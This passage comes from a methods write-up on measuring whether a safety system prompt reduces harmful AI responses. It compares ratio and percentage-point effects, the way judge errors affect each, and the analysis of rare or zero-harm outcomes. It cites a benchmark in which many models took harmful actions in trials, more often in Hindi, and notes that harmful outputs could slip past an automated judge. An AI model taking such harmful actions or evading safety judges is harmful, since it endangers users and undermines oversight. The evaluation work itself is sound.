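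Groups A, B and C have the same ratio, but their falls in percentage points are very different. B and D fell by the same number of points but have different ratios. Group C could not have matched B's fall of 5 points because it started at 1%. If groups start from different rates and the instruction has any effect, that effect cannot be the same in every group on both the ratio and percentage-point scales.

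Causal forests and doubly robust scores normally estimate differences in percentage points. If a forest separates group A from group C, the difference is real, but it may only reflect how common harm was in each group before the change. Differences are the right scale for deciding where a change prevents the most harm, because multiplying a group's difference by its number of requests gives the number of harmful responses avoided. Ratios are better for checking whether the instruction works less well for some kinds of prompt. The choice of scale can reverse a ranking, as it did for Claude and GPT-5.2 in Cartagena and Teixeira's study. Reporting each group's rates under both versions lets readers calculate either the difference or the ratio.

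Judge errors affect the two scales differently. If a judge has no false positives and misses the same share of harmful responses from both versions, the ratio is unchanged because the sensitivity cancels. False positives distort the ratio badly when harm is rare. With the English judge, group C's rates would appear as 5.9% and 5.45%, an 8% reduction instead of the true 50%.

People could therefore review every response that the judge flags and remove the false positives. In the running example, they would review fewer than 500 of the 4,000 responses. The system change would then reduce the rate of confirmed harmful responses from 9.5% to 4.75% in English and from 6.5% to 3.25% in Hindi. Both rates halve, so the false language difference disappears on the ratio scale even though the judge is much worse in Hindi. The method still fails if the system change makes harmful responses harder for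 the judge to detect, so people should also check a random sample of the responses it passed.

### When nothing harmful happens

Ratios become unstable as outcomes become rarer, and they are undefined when neither version produces any harm. If group C had 100 prompts, the old version would give no harmful responses in about 37% of samples. An 80% chance of detecting the half-percentage-point fall in group C's harm rate would require about 2,800 prompts, if the shares of prompts that improve and get worse are each a tenth of what they are in the running example.

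In Lumen-bench, Bonás and colleagues ran each model with a neutral system prompt and with one that added instructions to refuse unethical requests, a change much like the one in the running example. Across 30 models, harmful actions occurred in 13.6% of trials with the neutral prompt and 2.8% with the ethical one. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 took no harmful actions in 6,480 trials each.

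The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates effects as ratios of *odds* (the harmful rate divided by the safe rate), with a separate baseline for each model. For a model with no harmful outcomes, the best-fitting baseline is infinitely low and any odds ratio fits equally well, so they had to leave out the three safest models. Among the remaining 27, which each produced at least one harmful outcome, the neutral prompt multiplied the odds of a harmful action by 11.5, with an interval from 6.5 to 20.1. The difference in harmful rates can be calculated for all 30 models, and the observed difference is zero for the three that the regression excluded. The average difference is 10.9 points with those three included and about 12.1 without them.

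Another drawback of odds ratios for subgroup analysis is that the ratios within groups do not average to the overall ratio. If a change multiplied the odds by 10 both in a group that starts at 1% and in an equally large group that starts at 50%, the overall odds ratio would be 2.9. For the same reason, the overall rates in Lumen-bench imply an odds ratio of only 5.6, about half the regression estimate. Confounding cannot explain that gap, since every model answered the same requests under both prompts. Differences in percentage points do average to the overall difference.

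The floor at zero also hides differences between languages. With the ethical prompt, 14 of the 30 models took harmful actions more often in Hindi than in English, four did so less often, and 12 were tied, mostly at zero. With the neutral prompt, only four were tied. A tie at zero is weak evidence that a model is equally safe in both languages. Each rate comes from 648 trials, made up of six variants of each of 108 scenarios. When none of the trials is harmful, the upper limit of an exact 95% interval is 0.6% if all the trials are independent and 3.4% if the variants of a scenario always give the same result.

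More trials of the same kind would add little information about a model that already almost never fails. An evaluator who wants to know whether an instruction helps such a model, or helps it less in Hindi, needs harder prompts on which the old version sometimes fails. The result would apply to those harder prompts, so the evaluator should report it separately from the effect on ordinary ones.
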